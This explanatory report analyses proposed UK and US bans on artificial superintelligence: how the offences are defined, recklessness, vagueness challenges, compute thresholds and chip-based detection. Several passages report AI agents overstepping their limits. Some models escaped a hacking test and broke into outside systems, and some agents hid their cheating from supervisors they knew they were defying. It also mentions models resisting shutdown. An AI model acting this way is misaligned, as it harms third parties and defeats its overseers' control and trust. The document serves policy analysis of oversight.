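# Legal bans on artificial superintelligence: who would monitor compliance, with what money and how much independence

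## The proposed bans and why enforcement is the hard part

A legal ban on artificial superintelligence is a statute or treaty that forbids anyone to build, run or release AI systems that are more capable than humans. In September 2026, legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States introduced bills for such bans. By early December neither bill had become law, and the British government had refused to support the UK bill. If either passed, enforcing it would require someone to check whether companies were complying, and funding for that work.

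Artificial superintelligence has no settled definition. Broadly, the term covers an AI system that exceeds human ability across most domains, or one that could overpower human authorities. Either property can occur without the other. For example, a system that is good at hacking and little else might cripple a state. The British bill defines superintelligence by the second property, and the American bill by either. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as a step beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could equal human reasoning, and treats both as still theoretical. However, Lord Leong, answering for the British government in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, said that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

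### How companies train a frontier model

Any such system would probably come from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that can't yet do anything useful. In the first and usually longest stage, pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run text and other data through the model. After each batch, a program compares the model's predictions with what came next in the data and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Engineers then train the model further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers or tasks scored for success. They test it, often use it inside the company, and may eventually release it. A legislature has to decide which of these steps to forbid, and inspectors have to be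 able to tell them apart.

Compute is the processing capacity of those chips. Engineers count its use in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. They often approximate that total as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate the correction to the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

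The American bill uses that figure as its threshold. Systems at or above 10²⁵ operations count as "advanced" and fall under a temporary pause, The Standard reported in *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice as many. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the threshold is below what a model more than three years old required.

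A calculation from the hardware gives the same number. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers typically use. If a large run sustains 40% of that, 10²⁵ operations take 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days, which is ten thousand chips working for 29 days. Ten thousand chips fill a good part of a data centre and draw more than ten megawatts, so they are hard to hide, much harder than a researcher's idea for getting the same result from a tenth of the chips.

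### From an open letter to Parliament

The demand for a ban drew wide public attention on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing so. The one-sentence statement left open who would enforce the prohibition.

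A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours a halt, published a draft international agreement that partly filled the gap. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that capped the size of training runs, restricted some AI research and checked one another's compliance, mainly by tracking AI chips.

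In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI brought the idea of a ban to Parliament. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and began by thanking the group for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, more than 125 British lawmakers backed a ControlAI campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security (Fortune, 2026). Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that he had signed an open letter for an international prohibition. He also worked with ControlAI on a narrower measure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last-resort power for a minister to order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

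In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and compromised Hugging Face, a site on which developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It blamed a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that had left the models with unintended internet access, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* None of these models was a superintelligence, but the incidents showed that a developer can lose track of its own systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its breach, which is reason to doubt that an outside inspector would notice sooner.

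### The British bill and the government's answer

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation they propose, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. ControlAI had drafted the text with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, and presents it in *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, as well as "monitoring and control powers". The bill would also restrict precursors, meaning the resources, capabilities and lines of research that lead towards such a system.

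The government rejected the bill the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not back a ban but were "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to change course. According to Stan, the reply was that the bill was not the right approach.

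The refusal matched the government's earlier position. In a November 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra told Parliament that ministers must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously and that Britain already regulates AI under existing rules. Ministers also rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A month after Sobel's speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

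The bill had poor prospects because ministers did not back it. As Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the government controls most of the time in the Commons, so private members' bills, which backbenchers bring, very rarely become law. Parliament had scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, for Friday 13 November, but it appears not to have taken place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for second reading that day, and Sobel's is not among them. The Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to open a debate on the risks of advanced AI on 19 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which would be odd if MPs had debated a ban six days earlier. Backbench debates do not make law, and a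 private member's bill lapses when the parliamentary session ends.

On 30 November Burnham agreed with much of the campaigners' assessment of the risks but did not adopt the ban they proposed. He told the Liaison Committee, the panel of MPs that questions prime ministers, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. He was relaying a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, which held this view but was "highly uncertain". In the letter, the institute also warned that nobody has reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

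Burnham proposed the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and he plans to seek agreement on it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. But in 10 Downing Street's release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he only asks companies to be transparent and offers them the Institute's help with evaluation. Nothing in the release would make superintelligence unlawful or require companies to give the Institute access.

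### The American bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the text on 23 September. Their bill goes further than the British one. Besides a permanent ban, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, it would halt work on advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, so the length of the pause would depend on how fast the government could build a regulator. During the pause, The Standard reported, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems the bill covers, or deploy those they had yet to release.

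Some of the support came from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), quoted endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but said the bill was unlikely to pass. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

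Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Casar's House version, H.R. 10538, followed a day later and went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. As of early November, according to The Standard, neither bill had moved past referral.

The midterm elections of 3 November somewhat improved the bans' prospects. Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from day one, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The bills would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber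 to override his veto. Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to a WSOC-TV report that also included Burnham's warning. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

### What enforcement requires

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, ran into the enforcement problem before either national legislature did. It voted 7–0 for an ordinance banning superintelligence, but on 19 November 2026 the mayor, Kerry Thomson, announced that she would veto it. She accepted that AI carries risks but objected, in Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), that the ordinance did not say how the city would identify violations, what authority it had over them or what enforcement would take. She found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling".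 The ordinance's author, Dave Rollo, conceded that it was unenforceable for now but hoped it would prompt other cities to act.

National governments are better placed because they can license data centres, control chip exports and send people to prison. But a national ban still faces Thomson's questions, and has to answer more of them. Prosecutors must be able to prove the offence before the harm occurs, since a system able to overpower the authorities might make a later trial impossible. There must be some way to detect the offence, whether from chips and power use, company records or the behaviour of the models themselves. Inspectors need the legal right to enter data centres and laboratories, and enough technical skill to understand what they find. Inspections must continue for as long as the ban does, so they need funding in quiet years as well as in the year after a scandal. Inspectors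 must also be free to report findings that embarrass a rich company or a minister who has courted it. Somebody must then have the power to stop the work before the system is finished.

Opponents of a ban argue in part that no government can do all this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead proposed slowing it by law, with independent evaluators inside the companies and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar replied the same night that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The two disagree about the goal, but Amodei's plan would need much of the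 same enforcement as a ban, because a waiting period is a temporary prohibition and someone outside the company has to be able to tell whether the company has complied.

Rival states are the harder part of Amodei's objection, because no domestic inspector can enter a Chinese data centre. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, had resisted a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Both bills would direct their governments to seek such an agreement. Roll Call reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". Under an agreement like that, each government would have to let foreign inspectors examine some of its most valuable computing sites, or find another way to prove to a rival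 how its chips were being used.

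## Writing the offence so that a court can apply it

To convict anyone under either bill, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the defendant did and in what state of mind. Both elements depend on how the law defines superintelligence. Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so there is no existing example to compare the defendant's system with.

ControlAI's draft of the British bill dates from May 2026, four months before Sobel introduced his bill. An MP needs only a title to introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill and often publishes the text shortly before second reading, so the version MPs debate could differ from the draft. The American sponsors have described their definition in several ways since September, but a court would apply the wording of their bill.

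### How the definitions differ

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, raised the threshold to exceeding human performance across most domains. Under both versions, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity. ControlAI's draft covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because of its power over four public authorities, and makes no comparison with human ability.

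| | US summary, 3 September | US release, 23 September | UK draft, section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them | None |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains | None |
| Power | Can plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Can destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government | Can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or disable the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
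| Systems that fall short but could easily be modified | Included in the comparison with humans | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Changing "match" to "exceeds" narrows the ban considerably, because the earlier wording would also have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition from September 2026, OpenAI's president had just declared that "we are in the AGI era". Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have presented that remark to a jury as evidence.

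Even the later wording leaves open which humans the court should compare the model with. Suppose an expert witness tests a model in 20 fields, and it outscores a typical adult in 18 of them but the best specialist in only six. The model exceeds human performance across most domains only if the court compares it with the typical adult. The result also depends on how the fields are divided. If the model is good at mathematics, a prosecutor would want to count algebra, geometry and statistics separately.

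The disempowerment test avoids that argument but is harder to prove, because nobody can let a system try to overpower humanity to show that it could. Prosecutors would have to test component abilities, such as hacking and deception, and ask experts whether these would together be enough. The Associated Press, which saw the bill before its release, uses the phrase "plan and execute" in its account in the Los Angeles Times, so prosecutors may have to prove that the system could carry out such a plan as well as write one.

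Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a third version from the senator's office, which would also outlaw systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the one-page summary, the new federal department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. If a company's model resisted being switched off in a test, the company might have committed a crime under the version Gizmodo quotes, whereas under the summary it would have a fault to fix.

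The British test is narrower because it names the authorities at risk. Damage well short of humanity's disempowerment is enough to meet it. A model that could break into police and intelligence networks and hide its tracks might "circumvent" those bodies. The prosecutor would then have to prove that serious damage to national security could follow, probably with secret evidence, since a public account of how to disable the armed forces would itself be dangerous. Section 3 doesn't require the system to act on its own, so it could cover a hacking system that a foreign intelligence service directs. The ban also binds the Crown, including Britain's own intelligence agencies.

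### Why the law has to apply before the system exists

A ban that covered only finished systems would come too late. Even the developer might not know in time that it was building a banned system, because engineers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training.

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft therefore makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities "designed to develop" a superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, whether or not anyone succeeds. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 similarly punishes people for preparing an attack even if it never happens. But bomb-making materials are good evidence of a terrorist's purpose, whereas a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one training a better chatbot. Some companies have said openly that they aim to build superintelligence, and Meta put the word in the name of a laboratory, but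 they would presumably stop saying so once it became evidence of a crime.

The draft would restrict precursors, which inspectors can observe before a superintelligence exists. It divides them into resources, skills and accelerants, and the Home Secretary would list the precursors in each category by regulation.

A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to building a superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list compute as one, counting only chips designed mainly for AI work, and may add other resources. Listing compute lets the government require major suppliers, such as cloud companies, to record who uses their chips and for what. It does not make using compute unlawful or cap how much anyone may use.

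A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary must list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

The AI must be able to do these things independently. Under section 5, a system is independent if the human's part is nominal, limited to providing access or following the system's directions, or otherwise too small to amount to meaningful control. If a hacker uses a model but chooses each target and method, the hacker's success is therefore not evidence that the model has the skill.

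Under section 7, activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills count as facilitating superintelligence. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. The draft sets no minimum level, so the rule covers weak systems too, and good intentions are no defence. A security company that trains an AI to break into its clients' networks, to find weaknesses before criminals do, would be improving the AI's ability to hack. A hedge fund that improves a fully automated trading system might be improving its ability to obtain money. The general definition in section 5 covers only skills that are a sign of approaching superintelligence, and the fund could argue that better trading is not. The regulations should settle this point before anyone has to argue it in a trial for an offence that can carry a life sentence.

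A precursor accelerant is a research goal that, if achieved, would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The Home Secretary must list automated AI research and development as one. This means enabling AI systems to do, with "material autonomy", a substantial part of the work of building AI, from choosing hypotheses to training models and designing chips. Intentionally engaging in automated AI research and development is a separate offence under section 14. The concern is that AI that builds better AI could improve faster than inspectors could follow.

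These precursor rules have no effect until the Home Secretary makes the regulations. The draft gives ministers six months to set up schemes for whistleblowers and for companies that report themselves, but sets no deadline for listing precursors. A government that disliked the Act could leave the lists empty for some time, and campaigners would probably have to go to court to make it fill them.

### Recklessness

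A developer could produce a superintelligence without meaning to, so section 7 also covers reckless development. A prosecutor would first have to prove a substantial risk that the defendant's activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. They would then have to prove that the defendant failed to give due consideration to the risk, or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so.

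Section 8 makes both steps easier. It presumes a substantial risk if the defendant's activities led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. It also treats the defendant's breach of the safety rules that the Home Secretary must make under section 13 as enough to establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The breach must have happened at the time and had a material connection with the risk.

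Suppose the rules require developers to filter hacking material out of their training data. A company trains a general coding model without the filter, and tests show that the model breaks into networks far more often than its predecessor did, though the company never wanted this. Once the prosecutor proves the improvement, the court presumes the risk. If the prosecutor also proves that the filter was missing, the court can find the company reckless. The prosecutor does not have to show that the model is anywhere near a superintelligence. The company could point to extra precautions, but only those meant to prevent a superintelligence from being developed, so keeping the finished model in a secure building would not help.

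ControlAI's test for recklessness is stricter than the usual English one because it also covers developers who never thought about the risk. In *R v G* (2003), a case about two boys aged 11 and 12 who started a fire behind a shop, the House of Lords held that defendants charged with criminal damage are reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The stricter test is easier to justify for AI companies than for children, because the reasonable person in section 8 has the defendant's own expertise, and a frontier developer has little excuse for not considering the risk.

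The presumption of substantial risk is harder to defend. Section 8 does not explain how a defendant could rebut it, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence. In *R v Lambert* (2001), the House of Lords considered a clause in drugs law that placed the burden of proof on the defendant. It read the clause as requiring him only to raise some evidence, which the prosecution then had to disprove. A court would probably read section 8 the same way, so the prosecutor would have to prove the risk in any case that a company seriously contested.

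The American bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill's prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. American courts usually define recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence that an executive knew of the risk, such as a test report or a warning from staff. This requirement gives executives a reason not to read test reports. The British draft removes that incentive by treating a failure to consider the risk as reckless.

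The British draft also extends liability further down a company. Under section 22, anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence is guilty too. An engineer on the project would have a defence only if they could show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. After the public warnings of the past few years, engineers at a frontier developer would struggle to show that they could not reasonably have known.

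### The American precursors and the compute line

The American bill has its own list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and bans AI systems that display them. Roll Call reported that they include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

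British developers would commit an offence by improving a skill, so their existing models would remain lawful. But a ban on systems that display a characteristic could apply to existing models as soon as it took effect. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

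The objection has some force. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the sponsors said that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. If any ability to deceive humans is enough, those agents had it. "Uplift" also needs a baseline, because a good chemistry textbook gives a weapons designer some help. Tom's Guide expects that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but that holds only if the statute or the department's rules set a threshold for each characteristic.

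A compute threshold avoids these disputes. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, and a prosecutor can prove it afterwards from the company's records and electricity use, without expert opinion on what the model might do to humanity. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the American bill uses its threshold only for the temporary pause. The permanent ban relies on the descriptive definition. S. 2938, another Senate bill, combines the two kinds of test. According to Congress Docket, it applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and allows a different definition if the Secretary of Energy sets one by rule and Congress approves it. The bill defines superintelligence separately, partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance.

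A compute threshold measures how much computation was used to train a model, not how dangerous the model is. A very large weather model might exceed it, and a dangerous hacking model might not, particularly as developers learn to do more with less compute. The threshold works well as a trigger for a licence or an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning someone for building a superintelligence.

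### Would Anthropic commit the British offence?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a court would want better evidence, but the figure shows how the accelerant offence might work in practice.

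The offence applies only if a substantial part of the steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in London, so a British prosecutor would have to look at the work London staff do or direct. The prosecutor would then have to show that the AI does the research "to a substantial extent", for which the draft gives no percentage. In *R v Golds* (2016), a murder case, the Supreme Court held that "substantial" is an ordinary English word and that something can be more than trivial without being substantial. A quarter of a company's research would probably qualify, but the prosecutor would need to know the share for the British work.

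Most of the trial would be about material autonomy. Under section 6, an AI system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research, and no human specified or approved these before each material stage. A system that "leads" a project almost certainly influences its methods, so the court's finding would depend on whether a human had given the required approval before each stage.

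"Human supervision" could mean two different things. If Claude proposes an experiment and a researcher approves the design before Claude runs it, Claude does not have material autonomy, and Anthropic commits no offence even if every idea was Claude's. If Claude chooses and runs a series of experiments overnight and the researcher reviews the results in the morning, Claude probably has material autonomy, even if the researcher could have stopped it at any time. The 26% figure is compatible with either arrangement, so a prosecutor would need the approval records for particular projects to establish whether Anthropic was guilty.

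A company could satisfy this test without much human control. Under section 5, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" is disregarded when deciding whether an AI has a precursor skill, but section 6 has no such rule for approvals. One engineer who spent two minutes on each plan could approve 200 of them in under seven hours. On a literal reading, the company would be within the law even though the AI would be making nearly all the decisions. Parliament could close the gap by requiring the person who approves a plan to understand it and to have a realistic chance of rejecting it.

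Section 6 also describes an accelerant as an objective, while section 14 punishes "activities falling within the description" of one. A prosecutor could argue that a company commits the offence as soon as it works towards autonomous AI research, before any system can do it. The company would reply that an activity cannot be an objective. Section 6 also mistakenly defines material autonomy for the purposes of subsection (3), when the research it refers to is in subsection (2). Section 20 attaches a penalty to a minister's duty to review safety rules, when it should refer to a developer's failure to follow them. Courts can correct obvious slips but are more reluctant to do so in criminal statutes, so Parliament would need to fix these errors before passing the bill.

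The American bill could be a bigger problem for Claude. If it bans the capacity to modify its own functions or to develop new AI, approval by Anthropic's staff at each stage might not matter, because the model has that capacity anyway.

### The objection that the offence is too vague

The American constitution forbids criminal laws that are too vague to follow. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The Court is also concerned about arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), it struck down a Californian law that required people who loitered to show "credible and reliable" identification, because the police could decide for themselves what that meant. Similarly, if the models of several companies arguably meet the definition of superintelligence,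 an administration could prosecute the company it dislikes and leave the others alone.

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the most useful precedent, the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how much risk was too much. The Court added that legislatures may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. By that reasoning, a comparison with human performance could survive if the law specified the humans and the tests, because a court would apply it to a real system and real test results. The disempowerment test is more vulnerable because the judge would have to imagine an event that has never happened and decide whether the system could cause it.

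Requiring proof of recklessness helps the prosecution answer a claim that the offence is too vague. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), which concerned drugs "substantially similar" to banned ones, the US Supreme Court observed that having to prove a defendant's knowledge reduces the problem of vagueness. Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge, so requiring it would help less.

British courts ask whether people could know in advance, if necessary with legal advice, that their conduct was criminal, and they tolerate a good deal of uncertainty. In *R v Misra* (2004), two doctors convicted of manslaughter argued that "gross" negligence was too uncertain because each jury decided what it meant, and the Court of Appeal rejected the argument. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Cantoni v. France* (1996), where a supermarket manager had sold products such as vitamin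 C without a pharmacist's licence. French courts disagreed about whether these were medicines, but the European Court held that a professional retailer should have taken advice. AI companies have plenty of lawyers who could give them such advice. A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so a vague offence is more likely to stay in force and lead to narrow interpretations and acquittals.

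Supporters of a ban reply that experts and regulators can supply the precision. The Resistbot petition credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the argument that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late to act on. American law allows much of this. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add drugs to the banned list, and so create new crimes. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to give the new department express power to define the terms.

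Regulations under section 13 of ControlAI's draft could set measurable tests for precursor skills, such as treating a rise of ten percentage points on a standard hacking test as a sign of material improvement. They would also have to fix the number of trials. If an old model succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts and a new one in 35, the measured rise is 15 points, but the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true rise could be as little as three. With 1,000 attempts for each model and the same success rates, the margin falls to about four points, and a court could be confident that the true rise exceeded ten points.

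The draft limits how much certainty these tests can provide. A threshold counts as evidence of improvement but is not conclusive, so a company that stayed below it could still face prosecution. Following every prescribed precaution is not a complete defence either. The Home Secretary's powers extend only to precursors, because section 3 provides no way to set a test for superintelligence itself. A safe harbour would help. If a company followed the rules and reported its test results honestly, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew of a danger the rules had missed.

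Prosecutors would probably rely most on the lesser charges. Section 13 of the British draft makes it an offence to ignore the prescribed precautions without a reasonable excuse, whatever the model turns out to be capable of. Under the American bill, companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models that meet certain technical requirements. To prove either charge, a prosecutor would need the rules, the company's records and someone able to verify those records.

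## Detecting prohibited training through chips and data centres

Proposals for detecting a banned training run start with the hardware, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and only a few companies can make them. Moving that many chips to another country also takes lorries, a new building and a grid connection, whereas a developer can copy code there in minutes.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing developers declare is what they claim, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing, either with spare computing time at known data centres or on hidden chips.

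### How many chips a banned run needs

The most detailed limits come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft agreement would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP
- ban further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP
- require advance approval and monitoring of other runs above 10²² FLOP
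- require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips

The 10²⁴ limit is a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the model is trained.

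An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 29 days on 1,000 chips and five years on 16. Scher and colleagues calculate two years for 16 chips because they assume 50% of peak and a less precise number format in which the H100 runs twice as fast.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions | Scher and colleagues' view of how hard they are to find | Their target for registration |
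|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Challenging | Year 2 |

The larger the clusters that can go unregistered, the faster somebody could break the ban unnoticed. If the law exempted clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips, a company with 999 could finish a banned training run in a month without telling anyone. With 16 chips, the run would take years, during which staff could report it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so requiring registration only above that number would affect few private individuals.

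The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Its text gives countries 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit, but its implementation plan allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. Someone who hid 99 chips for two years could finish two banned runs, even at the slower speed.

### From the factory to the register

Monitoring is easiest at the factory because few companies make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, and foreign inspectors could enter its factories only under an international agreement.

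Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its installation at a declared site. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them elsewhere.

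Chips already sold are harder to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that millions were already in use and knew of no central record of them. Old chips will still matter once new ones outnumber them, because a banned training run needs only 1,000 chips and a month. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 100 clusters of 1,000 chips.

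Governments could trace many of these chips through manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the past few years. They could also require owners to report their chips, offer to buy them, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved them to a monitored site. Those who moved their chips could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Smuggled chips would be missing from the final sales record, so police would have to find them by investigating dealers and repair shops.

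The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and how they were connected. Countries would update it every 90 days. A thousand chips could finish three banned training runs between updates, so the register would be of little use without the rules on moving chips and some on-site monitoring.

### What cloud companies would report in Britain

ControlAI's draft of the British bill relies on suppliers of computing and sets no chip limit. Under section 12, the Home Secretary would designate suppliers, starting with those that had a large share of the national total. Each designated supplier would have to hand over its customer records on request and file regular returns on its total capacity and on customers who took more than a set proportion of it. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using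 its chips to break the ban, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

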